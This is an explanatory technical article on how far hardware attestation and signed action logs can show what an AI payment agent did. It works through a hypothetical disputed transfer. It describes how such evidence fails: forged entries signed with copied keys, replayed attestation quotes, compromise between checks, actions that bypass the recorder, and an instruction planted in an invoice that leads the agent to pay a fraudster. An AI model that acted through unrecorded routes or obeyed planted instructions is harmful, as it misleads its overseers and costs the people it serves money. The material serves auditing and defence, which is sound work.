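# What Hardware Attestation and Action Logs Can Show About an AI Agent's Actions

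## What an attestation result and an action log are

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it is running. An AI agent is software that uses one or more large language models to choose and carry out actions, with little or no human intervention in each one. An action log is a record of what the agent did, protected in a way that exposes later changes. An observer (a customer, an auditor or an investigator) who has to judge the agent's conduct afterwards may have both a valid attestation result and a log. How far do the two together show that the recorded actions came from a trustworthy system?

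Kamimura (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording*, distinguishes attestation, which concerns whether a system is in a trustworthy state, from a record of behavior, which concerns what the system did. Neither can replace the other, because a machine can run exactly the approved software and still make a payment nobody wanted, and a carefully kept log can come from a machine nobody has checked.

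Both records use two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string, so matching hashes are very good evidence of matching data. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly that message, but it doesn't show that the message is true.

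### Attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the vocabulary that much later work uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334. The document names the parties to an attestation and what passes between them, but it doesn't prescribe a particular protocol. The first of these parties is the attester, which is the machine being examined.

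The process begins when that machine starts up. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before the bootloader runs. This hash is called a measurement. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, before starting it, and the kernel can measure an application in the same way. The measurements must be stored where the measured layer cannot rewrite them, since a corrupted bootloader could otherwise replace its own measurement with a good one. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it. Such a component is usually called a root of trust.

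Next, the verifier, which checks the machine, sends a fresh random number called a nonce. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a key that it protects. The signed statement is called a quote (RFC 9334 uses the broader word "evidence"). Because nobody could have predicted the nonce, the verifier knows that the hardware signed the quote after the nonce was sent, so an old quote will not pass. The nonce does not show when the machine took the measurements. It may have measured its software at startup, weeks before it signed.

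The verifier now needs two things from outside. The first is an endorsement, the hardware maker's signed statement that the signing key belongs to a genuine device. This is typically a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the hardware. Without it, anyone could generate a key pair on a laptop and sign whatever measurements they liked. The second is a set of reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The verifier compares the quote with these values under an appraisal policy, which may require an exact match or allow any version on a list. The verifier then issues an attestation result, signed with its own key. The result may be a simple yes or no, or include detailed claims about the machine.

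Finally, a relying party acts on the result under its own policy. A bank's payment system, for example, might refuse to transact with any machine that lacks a good result. This saves the bank work, because it needs a trust relationship only with the verifier, which deals with the hardware makers and their certificates. But the bank also inherits any mistake in the verifier's reference values or policy.

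RFC 9334 describes two ways for results to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. An auditor who arrives after a dispute has begun will often be closer to the passport model, working with results that someone else requested and stored.

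Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a choice that one party makes about another system, while trustworthiness is a quality of that system that can inform the choice. An attestation result is an input to that choice, but a relying party can have a valid result and still decline to trust the machine, for instance because the approved software is poor.

### TPMs and TEEs

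Two kinds of hardware commonly produce quotes, and they support rather different statements.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or a software emulation of one, that stores measurements and signs quotes. It keeps a running summary of what the machine loaded. When a new measurement $m$ arrives, the TPM replaces the current value $r$ of a register with

$$r' = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Software can add to the register but cannot take a measurement back out, short of restarting the machine. The final value therefore depends on every item and on the order in which the items arrived. But a TPM does not go looking for anything to measure. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, some other component has to feed it the values, and a verifier is relying on the TPM and that component together. What comes out is a record of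 a whole machine: firmware, bootloader, kernel, and whichever programs the operating system has instructions to measure.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. Some TEEs isolate a single program, while others, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, isolate an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others). The processor encrypts the isolated memory and measures what it loads there at the start. The attestation quote covers only that program or virtual machine, not everything on the host.

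The difference matters most when the observer has doubts about the operator, the party that runs the agent and controls the machines. A TPM can help show that the operator's server started with approved software, but an administrator with full rights can still log in and interfere with a running program. A TEE is meant to prevent that interference. But its quote leaves out most of the surrounding machine, and it may not cover databases or network services that the agent depends on outside the isolated area.

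### What goes into an action log

Agent logs have no settled format, but two recent proposals give a good idea of what a log contains. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the IETF that expire after six months, so neither is a standard.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) sorts log entries into five types: messages to and from the agent, calls to tools, the results tools return, reasoning text where the agent exposes it, and system events such as a change of permissions. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a bank's interface for making transfers. Tool calls tend to matter most in a dispute because the agent affects the world mainly through them. An identifier can link each call to its result, so a reader can tell a payment the agent attempted from one the bank reported as complete.

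*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) covers approvals in more detail. Every record carries a time, the agent's identity and version, and an outcome: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. An escalation record names the person or system the agent referred the decision to. If a human overrode the agent, the log can hold a reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. Each record also has a field for whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft requires a record of the authorization before any money moves and expects a second record afterwards with the outcome. The order matters because a record written after a payment cannot show that any check took place before the money moved.

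The two drafts differ on how much content to keep. The conversation format has room for the prompts, the arguments of each tool call and the results. To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their hashes instead. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a text is the original, but cannot recover the text from the hash. If the log holds hashes instead of text, someone (most likely the operator) still has to produce the instructions behind a disputed transfer. Payment-card guidance leans towards keeping the content somewhere. In their draft on conversation records, Birkholz and colleagues quote the PCI Security Standards Council's advice that logging should, where possible, let an auditor examine the prompts and reasoning behind an AI system's output.

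The timestamp in a log entry may come from a clock the operator controls. RFC 9334 notes that in many TEEs the only available clock is outside the protected area, so code inside cannot rely on it.

In practice, the agent's own software or the framework around it often writes the log, and the operator keeps it. Sharif considers this the weaker arrangement because an agent that records itself could omit or alter records of its actions without anyone outside noticing. Sharif prefers a separate recorder with its own signing key, such as a gateway that sees each request before passing it on. This is an improvement, but the claim that such a recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records" goes too far if the same operator runs both the agent and the gateway. The recorder is then independent of the agent but not of the operator, who has the most to lose from an embarrassing entry. Mih (2026),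 in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, describes the resulting problem when two organizations' agents deal with each other: one side keeps the record and can edit it, the other side can deny it, and disputes come down to "my-log-versus-your-log". Signatures and hash chains make later edits easier to detect, but they cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

### Why the question has become practical

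AI agents now spend real money. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that run transactions across organizational boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. It also cites a figure that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to a service. If several agents share a key, a bank may be unable to tell from the key which of them sent a transfer. Anyone trying to find out then has to rely more on each agent's own log.

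On August 25, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification for signed records that link an attestation of an agent's environment to the agent's software, policies and tool use. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing products, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. That two major processor makers took part suggests that the industry expects customers to ask for this kind of evidence.

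PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the download page for TRACE's software library, labels the June version a developer preview that may change in ways that break compatibility before version 1.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the library had nearly 135,000 downloads within ten weeks. Automated systems account for many downloads of such packages, so the figure indicates interest but is a poor guide to how many agents produce TRACE records.

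In the same article, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, predicts that once TRACE is widely used, people will be able to set limits on agents and "prove what they actually did". That is a much stronger claim than anything in the RFC 9334 architecture, which concerns the state of a system. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a sound credential for an agent does not establish how it will behave. A log might fill that gap by recording what the agent did, provided the observer has reason to believe the log.

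### A disputed payment

In a hypothetical case, a company pays an operator to run a payment agent on the operator's cloud machines. The agent pays the company's bills, and on one day it logs 1,000 actions, numbered 1 to 1,000. The system is due for attestation at 00:00, 12:00 and 24:00, and the verifier issues a valid result each time. The company disputes entry 731, a transfer timestamped 17:40. An auditor receives the three attestation results and the log and must say what they show.

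| Role in RFC 9334 | What the role supplies | Who fills it in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence, such as a quote | The operator's cloud machine that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Endorsements | The hardware maker |
| Reference value provider | Reference values | The developer of the agent's software |
| Verifier | Attestation results | A verification service |
| Relying party | A decision based on the results | The auditor, who is the observer |

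Three attestations in a day is a fairly high number. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as foundational to confidential computing, but it describes continuous attestation while a system runs as still largely undefined. Even so, the disputed entry falls 5 hours and 40 minutes after one attestation and 6 hours and 20 minutes before the next.

The company's complaint could have several explanations, all compatible with three valid attestation results and a log that contains entry 731. The agent may never have made the transfer, and somebody may have written the entry later. The agent may have made the transfer after somebody tampered with its software during the afternoon. Or the approved software may have been running all along, and the agent misread an invoice or followed an instruction that a fraudster had planted in one.

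## The conclusion and the assumptions it needs

The auditor wants to conclude that entry 731 accurately records something a trustworthy system did. Neither the attestation results nor the log can support that conclusion alone. The auditor has to combine them in an argument that also depends on assumptions found in neither record.

### Kamimura's informal argument

Kamimura makes a simple version of the argument in a July 2026 Internet-Draft. A successful attestation gives assurance that a machine's software matches the reference values, its hardware is genuine and its identity is valid. It gives no assurance about what the machine will do afterwards, and it leaves no record of what the machine did. A behavioral record lists actions in order and exposes later tampering, but a compromised system can produce a well-formed false record as easily as a sound system can produce a true one.

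Suppose attestation finds the system in a known-good state at time T1, and the log covers the period from T1 to T2. Kamimura reasons that if the system stayed in the attested state throughout, an observer could consider the log more trustworthy. This modest conclusion depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. In the disputed payment, T1 is 12:00 and the log entry is timed 17:40.

Kamimura lists five gaps that remain even when an observer has both records:

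- The system's state can change immediately after the check.
- No cryptographic link ties an attestation result to particular log entries.
- A trustworthy system can have a bug in its logging code.
- A system can pass attestation and still leave events out of its log.
- An attacker can compromise the logging infrastructure separately from the attested system.

The draft proposes no remedy for any of these, and it does not sort them by the conclusions they could undermine, although that distinction matters to an auditor. Entry 731 may still be exactly what the agent wrote even if the log omits some other payment. But without a link between the log and the machine, the attestation results cannot help show who wrote entry 731, even if the log is complete.

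### Six claims and what each one adds

It helps to split the auditor's conclusion into six claims of rising strength. Each needs a premise that the claims above it do not.

| | Claim | Premise it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has changed the log since somebody committed to it. | The hash function is sound, and the observer has a commitment that the operator could not replace. |
| 2 | A given key signed the log. | The signature scheme is sound, and the observer got the public key from a reliable source. |
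| 3 | Only known software on genuine hardware held that key. | The endorsement is correct, the measurement covers the software that used the key, and the key never left that software's control. |
| 4 | That software was still in its attested state when it wrote the entry. | Nothing altered the running software between the check and the entry. |
| 5 | The entries match what the agent did, and nothing relevant is missing. | The recorder works correctly and sees every route by which the agent can act. |
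| 6 | The observer can rely on the system for this kind of action. | The approved software handles such actions well, including when somebody tries to mislead it. |

A commitment here is a hash of the log that somebody publishes or hands over at a known time. If the operator keeps the only copy of the hash, an employee can rewrite entry 731 the next morning and recompute every hash that depends on it, and the new log will be as consistent as the old one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore recommends that an auditor check a supposedly tamper-proof log against a checkpoint that another party holds. Even an outside checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when it was made. If the operator sends out a hash at midnight, the employee has more than six hours after 17:40 to edit the entry.

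An unaltered log may also have been written by someone other than the agent. If a forger invents a log, signs it with their own key and supplies the matching public key, the signature will verify. The auditor therefore needs to get the agent's public key from another source, preferably one that predates the dispute, such as the contract between the company and the operator.

The argument uses attestation to support the claim about software and hardware, and this is the step where it is easiest to conclude too much. Suppose the signing key is stored in an ordinary file, and an administrator copies it to a laptop and signs a forged entry 731 there. The approved software is still running undisturbed on the genuine machine, so all three attestation results are valid, but they are unrelated to the entry. Kamimura describes related tricks, such as passing the verifier's challenge to a healthy machine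 while a compromised one produces the log. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), another Internet-Draft, similarly notes that a valid permit for one action and a valid approval for another do not together authorize either action.

The log needs a binding, a cryptographic link showing that each entry came from the attested system. Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that without one, a signature shows that a record was signed with a key held by the agent's software, but not what that software was. An operator could replace the model or disable a safety filter, and the records would still be well formed and correctly signed.

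Even with a binding, good attestations before and after a log entry do not prove that the machine's state was good in between. An intruder might exploit a flaw in the running agent at 14:00 and make it sign a false entry at 17:40, without extracting the key. If the intruder then restarts the machine, the 24:00 attestation shows approved software, just as the 12:00 attestation did. The restart may not be necessary, because startup measurements stay the same when somebody alters a program in memory.

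The later result, issued at 24:00, could even rest on a quote from noon if the verifier doesn't compare the nonce in the quote with the one it issued. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), Sokolov sent quotes from an emulated TPM to Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. The scheme that Veraison used for these quotes checked the signature and the measurements, but it never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison had issued. When Sokolov replayed an old quote in a new session, Veraison still returned the verdict "affirming". After Sokolov added the comparison, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in the new one.

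Even if the software was intact at 17:40, its recorder might have a bug, such as logging each amount before currency conversion. The bug is part of the approved software, so the software would still pass attestation. The recorder might also miss some actions. If the agent can reach the bank by a second route that the recorder does not monitor, the log can run from 1 to 1,000 without a gap while the bank carries out 1,001 transfers. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of AI agents do, gives every event on a channel a sequence number so that a dropped record leaves a visible gap, but this works only on channels that the recorders monitor.

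Zhao concludes that testing a log for completeness requires a separate record that the agent does not write, which in this case would be the bank's list of transfers. How much the auditor needs that record depends on the question. If the company asks only whether the agent made the 17:40 transfer, gaps elsewhere in the log matter little. Zhao's rules cover claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy. One authenticated violation contradicts such a claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable and the auditor names the missing record. For example, 1,000 compliant entries can't show that the agent made no unapproved payments that day unless the auditor also has evidence that the log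 includes every payment.

The bank's list also shows that an auditor doesn't have to establish the six claims in order. The list can be good evidence that a transfer took place even if nobody ever attested the operator's machine. But it may not show whether the agent sent the instruction or somebody else used the agent's credentials.

The claim about reliance can fail even when all the others hold. Suppose a fraudster plants an instruction in an invoice. The approved software, running unmodified on genuine hardware, reads the invoice, pays the fraudster and logs the payment accurately. Otsuka and colleagues write more generally that a TEE will execute whatever code it is given, an audit trail will record whatever the agent does, and neither can verify that the agent's intent was legitimate. The premise that the software handles invoices well needs other support, such as tests or a history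 of similar payments.

### How formal proofs reach their conclusions

Some researchers have replaced informal arguments of this kind with proofs, at least for the step from a signed measurement to the software behind it. *A Logic of Secure Systems and its Application to Trusted Computing* (Datta, Franklin and colleagues, 2009) presents a logic for reasoning about machines that share memory, restart and load code that may come from an attacker. The attacker in its model can run any program the model can express, intercept messages and reset machines, but cannot break cryptography or write to memory that another program has locked.

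One of their theorems concerns a machine that starts a bootloader, an operating system and an application in turn. Each stage measures the next into a TPM register before starting it. If the register begins at a fixed value $s$, and the three measurements are $m_B$, $m_O$ and $m_A$, it should end up holding

$$H(H(H(s \,\|\, m_B) \,\|\, m_O) \,\|\, m_A)$$

The theorem assumes that the startup process has locked the register, so that no other program can add to it. If the register then holds this value, the first programs to run after the last restart were that bootloader and then that operating system.

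The proof works backwards from the register's present value. Software can only add to the register, so this value implies each earlier value and, before those, a restart. After a restart, the machine always runs the same fixed code, which adds the bootloader's measurement and then jumps straight to the bootloader. If another measurement follows, the jump must have happened, because the lock prevents any other program from adding one. The same reasoning shows that the operating system ran.

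A register with the right value does not show that the application ran. No measurement follows the application's, so the machine may have measured the application and restarted before running it. In the disputed payment, the agent could well be the last program in the chain. The register value would then prove that the operating system underneath the agent ran, but not that the agent started.

Datta and colleagues add two assumptions so that a remote verifier can reach the same conclusion. The verifier must be distinct from the TPM, and the TPM must be honest, meaning that its signing key never leaks and it runs only the programs built into it. The verifier can then conclude that the machine started in the expected way at some time before the check finished. The proof doesn't limit how long before that was, and the machine can restart with different software as soon as it has sent its signature.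 The intruder in the disputed payment exploits a similar weakness.

A stronger theorem covers late launch, a processor feature that measures a small program and starts it in a protected session. The program adds the verifier's nonce to a register, does its work and then adds an end marker. Because the nonce comes before the work and the marker comes after it, the verifier can conclude that the program did its work after the nonce was generated and that it ran to completion. This holds only if the program performs those steps exactly once and in that order. Datta and colleagues checked this by hand in less than an hour for Flicker, a late-launch system whose security kernel has about 250 lines of C code. An AI agent's software is far larger, so an auditor is unlikely to get comparable assurance by reading it.

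The two methods also interfered with each other. While a machine was starting up, an attacker could use late launch to run a program that added the measurements of the approved operating system and application to the ordinary register, without running either. A verifier would have accepted the result. Datta and colleagues recovered their proof by assuming that the startup process keeps its lock on the register even during a late launch. Combining attestation with a log may carry a similar risk, because a mechanism that is secure by itself may stop being secure when another one is present.

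An observer also has to consider whether the evidence was altered before it arrived. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) describes a virus scanner that measures a running system, and a trusted component in the kernel that measures the scanner. The component gives its finding to the scanner, which passes on both findings. If an attacker has already corrupted the scanner, the scanner can rewrite the component's finding to hide the corruption, even if both measurements were sound when taken. An operator can likewise rewrite a log that reaches the auditor only through them, unless a signature or an outside commitment protects it first.

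*Logical Attestation*, by Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, describes an operating system called Nexus that bases its decisions on attributed statements. Each statement has the form "P says S", where P is a person, program or device and S is whatever P asserts. S may be false even when the attribution is correct. When a program sends a statement to another machine, Nexus attaches the chain of attribution, which runs from the TPM through the kernel to the program.

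The "speaksfor" relation means that if A speaks for B, whatever A says counts as something B says. In Nexus the kernel speaks for every process it runs, so a compromised kernel could issue statements in an agent's name. In this logic, good attestation and a bound log could let the auditor conclude only that "the agent on this machine says that it paid at 17:40". To conclude that the agent did pay then, the auditor has to decide to believe the agent on that subject.

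Sirer and colleagues distinguish three grounds for such a decision. An axiomatic basis for trust is someone's declaration that a program is trustworthy, as when a program is accepted because its hash is on an approved list. They object that a hash taken at launch does not adequately characterize a program whose behavior depends on its inputs, and this applies with some force to an agent that reads other people's invoices. An analytic basis comes from working out what a program can do. In one of their examples, an analyzer traces a program's communication channels and confirms that none leads to the disk or the network, so the program cannot use them to leak a sensitive file. A synthetic basis comes from confining or rewriting the program. A spending limit that the agent cannot override would be a synthetic basis for relying on it for small payments, even if nobody can predict how it will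 read a given invoice.

### Whether the combination proves anything more

Kamimura declines to claim that attestation and a log together have any combined security property, and warns that the combination does not automatically inherit the properties of either part. Sokolov argues that accountability for AI agents needs both, joined together. The two positions mostly concern different arrangements. Kamimura discusses two records with no binding between them, while Sokolov's whole case depends on a binding. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), Sokolov's Internet-Draft, calls it "load-bearing".

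Kamimura says a binding would require a protocol that links attestation results to particular log entries, protection against replay and substitution, a clear account of what the link proves, and a security analysis of the whole scheme. Sokolov has supplied a fair part of this. In the earlier of the two experiments, an emulated TPM signed a quote that covered the hash of an action's outcome and a fresh nonce. The check failed both when Sokolov presented a forged outcome with the same quote and when Sokolov replayed the quote under a new nonce. Because the hardware was emulated and the action record was synthetic, the experiment shows that the link can work but shows little about how well it would work in a real deployment.

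The analysis of the whole is less complete. Sokolov assumes an adversary who controls the agent's software, can write any record and can request quotes. The experiments test whether this adversary can swap the outcome under an existing quote, alter the quote or replay it, but not whether the adversary can write a false outcome and then obtain a quote over it. If the software looked normal at startup and an attacker took control later, the binding would tie a false record to a good measurement.

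Sokolov has also become more careful about what the combination achieves. In the July 2026 version of the preprint on hardware-rooted attestation, Sokolov claimed that an output could be traced to an attested and authorized origin "without taking the operator's word for any step". That is too strong, because software that the operator runs still writes the record. In the Internet-Draft of August 31, Sokolov concedes that even with a binding, the record is still the system's own report and nobody has independently observed the action. The draft also lists what an observer still has to trust, including the action recorder, the verifier and its policies, and the keys that authenticate permissions and results.

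The same draft treats permission separately from the machine's state. In its payment example, a person allows an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. Whoever relies on the record must check the supplier, the amount and the deadline, whatever the verifier concluded about the machine. Given these limits, little disagreement with Kamimura remains. Both authors accept that a binding does not correct faulty logging or omissions, and both treat a log without a binding as weak evidence about the system that produced it.

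For the disputed payment, the auditor therefore has to find out whether the operator's log has a binding. Without one, the three attestation results do not show which system wrote entry 731, even if the log is unaltered and correctly signed. If the log does have a binding, the auditor may be able to trace the entry to the attested software, and must then account for the 5 hours and 40 minutes since the noon check.

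## Checking the attestation result

An attestation result is a verifier's conclusion, and an auditor who holds only the result can check who signed it but little else. To check how the verifier reached that conclusion, the auditor needs the quote, its certificates, the reference values and policy that the verifier applied, and the verifier's record of the nonce it sent. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a result format called EAR, with an optional field for the complete original evidence. The field's intended readers include auditors. If the verifier in the disputed payment left that field empty and kept no copies of the quotes, the auditor cannot repeat any check on the machine and must rely on the verifier for all three results.

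### Signature, certificates and settings

The verifier checks the quote's signature first, because the other fields are unreliable if somebody could have altered them. When Sokolov flipped one byte in a signed quote, the verifier rejected it and reported a signature failure. The verifier then checks the certificate chain, which connects the signing key to the hardware maker. Each certificate authenticates the key below it, up to a trust anchor, which is a key the verifier already accepts. A valid chain to the maker's own key rules out a quote from a made-up device.

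The auditor should check what the verifier used as its trust anchor. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to store a single machine's key as the anchor, without relying on a manufacturer's certificate. Sokolov did this with an emulated TPM, and the verifier accepted its quotes although there was no physical security chip. If the operator supplied the verifier's stored key in the disputed payment case, a valid signature may show only that the operator's key signed the quote.

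Validating a certificate chain also requires checking whether the maker has revoked any certificate in it, for instance after a key leaked. An auditor examining a payment weeks later should check the current revocation list as well as the one from the day of the payment, because an attacker may already have had a key when the payment was made, even if its certificate was revoked only later.

A genuine processor can run outdated firmware with a known flaw and still produce quotes with a valid signature. The auditor therefore compares the firmware version in the quote with the maker's security notices. The auditor also checks the debug setting. TEEs commonly offer a debug mode that lets the host inspect the isolated memory. Developers need this mode, but it removes the protection against the operator. The quote usually records the debug setting in a separate field from the code's measurement,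 so the measurement can match even when debugging is on.

### Freshness

A quote can pass all of these checks and still be a month old. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish when the hardware signed it: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers.

When timestamps are used, the machine signs the time along with its measurements, and the verifier accepts the quote if its age is below some limit. The limit has to allow for differences between the machine's clock and the verifier's. The method also needs a clock that the operator can't set, which many TEEs lack.

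With a nonce, only the verifier has to keep time. If it sent the nonce at 12:00:00 and appraised the quote at 12:00:04, the signature was at most four seconds old, though the measurements may be far older. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the machine can report the delay $d$ between taking a measurement and signing it, so that the verifier can require

$$(t_{\text{appraised}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + d < L$$

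where $L$ is the greatest age the policy allows. A policy with a one-day limit would reject a server that measured its software at startup nine days ago, however fresh the signature. But $d$ is the machine's own figure, so this works only if the verifier already has reason to believe the machine about it.

Epoch identifiers suit a verifier with many machines to check, because it doesn't have to remember a nonce for each one. A distributor sends everyone the same identifier at intervals, each machine includes the latest one in its quote, and the verifier accepts quotes from the current or a very recent epoch. An attacker who delays the identifiers can make a verifier accept a quote from a past epoch as current, even if someone has compromised the machine since then. A well-designed channel can expose dropped or reordered identifiers, but Birkholz and colleagues concede that it cannot prevent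 this delay attack.

The result's age is separate from the quote's. An EAR result always includes its time of issue and may include an expiry time. If a bank accepted results for one hour after issue, it should have refused to rely on the noon result at 17:40, though the auditor can still use that result as evidence about noon.

The format also has fields for two nonces. One comes from whoever requested the result, and the verifier repeats it to show that the result is recent. The other comes from the quote and shows that the quote is recent. A reader could easily mistake the repeated nonce for evidence that somebody compared the two.

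### A replayed quote that passed

Project Veraison accepted a replayed quote in a test that Sokolov published in August 2026. Sokolov ran the test on one workstation in late June, with an emulated TPM as the machine under examination. Three of the TPM's registers received hashes of the phrases "firmware-v1", "bootloader-v1" and "kernel-v1", which stood in for real software. A fourth received the hash of the recorded outcome of a demonstration tool call. Sokolov gave Veraison the TPM's public key and the expected combined hash of the four registers, then requested a session, put the session's nonce into a quote and submitted the quote.

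Veraison judged this quote "affirming". It returned "contraindicated" for a quote over a different outcome and for the quote with the flipped byte.

Veraison missed the replay because it issues the nonce centrally but leaves the comparison to its schemes, the plug-ins that interpret each kind of quote. Sokolov searched the source code of the scheme in this test, tpm-enacttrust, for "nonce" and "extradata" (the quote field that holds the nonce) and found no matches. Veraison still repeated the session's nonce in its signed result, which gave the impression that the nonce had been checked.

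Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes. The other TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, also lacked the comparison. The schemes for Arm's connected devices (psa-iot), Arm's confidential virtual machines (arm-cca) and AMD's SEV-SNP (sevsnp) all had it. Only tpm-enacttrust was tested with a replay, so the finding about parsec-tpm comes only from reading the code.

The repair adds one line to the scheme and a short appraisal policy. The line copies the nonce out of the quote to where the policy can read it. The policy converts this nonce and the session's nonce to the same text encoding, compares them, and changes the verdict to "contraindicated" if they differ. With the repair, Veraison returned "contraindicated" for the replayed quote. The emulation matters little here, because the unrepaired scheme would also skip the comparison for a quote from a real chip.

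Sokolov reported the gap to Veraison's maintainers on June 28. On July 10 a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy, so whoever runs the verifier apparently still has to supply the comparison.

In the disputed payment, the auditor doesn't need to know the verifier's code to detect a replay of the noon quote at 24:00. The three stored quotes should contain different nonces, each matching the one the verifier recorded sending for that session.

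### Reference values and the verdict

After confirming that a quote is genuine and fresh, the auditor checks whether its measurements match the reference values. If the measurements cover the payment agent, for example, a match rules out that the operator started the machine with an edited copy of the agent. The auditor should get the reference values from the agent's developer, because an operator who can change the verifier's list of values can have any software approved.

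Verifiers have reported results in many incompatible ways. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary, AR4SI, that EAR and Veraison both use. A verifier can grade up to eight aspects of a machine: its identity, configuration, executables, file system and hardware, whether the host can read its memory, how it stores secrets, and where its data comes from. Each grade is a number in one of four tiers.

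| Tier | Standard values | What the verifier asserts | Example, for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | Nothing about this aspect | The evidence was insufficient |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The machine is sound in this respect | Genuine and supported |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | There is cause for concern | Genuine, but with known vulnerabilities |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The machine is untrustworthy in this respect | Not recognized, though it should be |

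EAR adds an overall status, which may be worse than the worst individual grade but not better, so an auditor should read both the status and the grades. In Sokolov's replay after the repair, the overall status was "contraindicated" while the grade for executables stayed at 2, an affirming value, because the policy changed only the status.

A verifier can give the overall status "affirming" without having examined everything. In an example from Fossati and colleagues, a protected virtual machine has this status although the verifier graded only its identity. The verifier may not have had reference values for the code inside, and a missing grade doesn't lower the status. In the disputed payment, such a result would not show whether the approved agent was running.

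Affirming grades also differ in the period they cover. For executables, a 3 means that only approved programs loaded during startup, while a 2 extends this to files and scripts loaded afterwards. Even a 2 depends on the quality of the evidence. Sokolov's emulated TPM received a 2 for hashes of three made-up phrases because they matched the values Sokolov had entered. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but their draft doesn't cover proof of how a verifier reached a particular grade.

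None of the eight aspects covers whether the machine acted correctly. The closest is the one for data sources, which calls for a warning when data comes from unattested systems. If the verifier graded this aspect, an agent that pays suppliers' invoices would presumably get that warning every day.

### Who runs the verifier

The verifier signs its result, so the auditor can detect a forgery or a later edit. As with the quote, the auditor needs to get the public key from a source other than the operator. But if the operator runs the verifier, the signature adds very little, because the operator can sign an "affirming" result without a quote to support it.

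An independent verifier can be hard to find in a cloud. Rezabek (2026) observes that the party running a protected virtual machine, the manager of the host and the cloud provider are typically one entity or have commercial agreements with each other. Microsoft's Azure Attestation, for example, checks TEE evidence and issues the resulting tokens. If the operator only rents machines from a provider, the provider's verifier is a reasonable check on the operator, but a weaker check on whether the provider's own hosts were sound.

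Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can ask the verifier to undergo attestation before accepting its results. This guards against malware in the verifier but not against a bad policy. An auditor who has the original quotes can also repeat the appraisal. Sokolov did this for the good quote with a small separate program, which confirmed the signature and the combined hash. The program would also have accepted the replayed quote, because it made the same two checks as Veraison. A second verifier helps most when someone has also reviewed which checks it makes.

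### When the model runs on an accelerator

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. A quote from the main processor's TEE covers the agent's software in the protected virtual machine, but by itself it does not cover the GPU. If the GPU is in its ordinary mode, someone who controls the host may be able to change the model's output on its way back to the agent, and the intact agent software would then act on the altered output. A GPU report alone does not identify the software that sends the prompts and makes the payments.

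NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, on its H100 and later GPUs, encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters of machines, says that a GPU in this mode can attest to its own state but must be paired with a processor that has a TEE, and that the processor is the trust anchor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, reports that NVIDIA's lack of transparency makes it difficult to evaluate whether the design meets its requirements.

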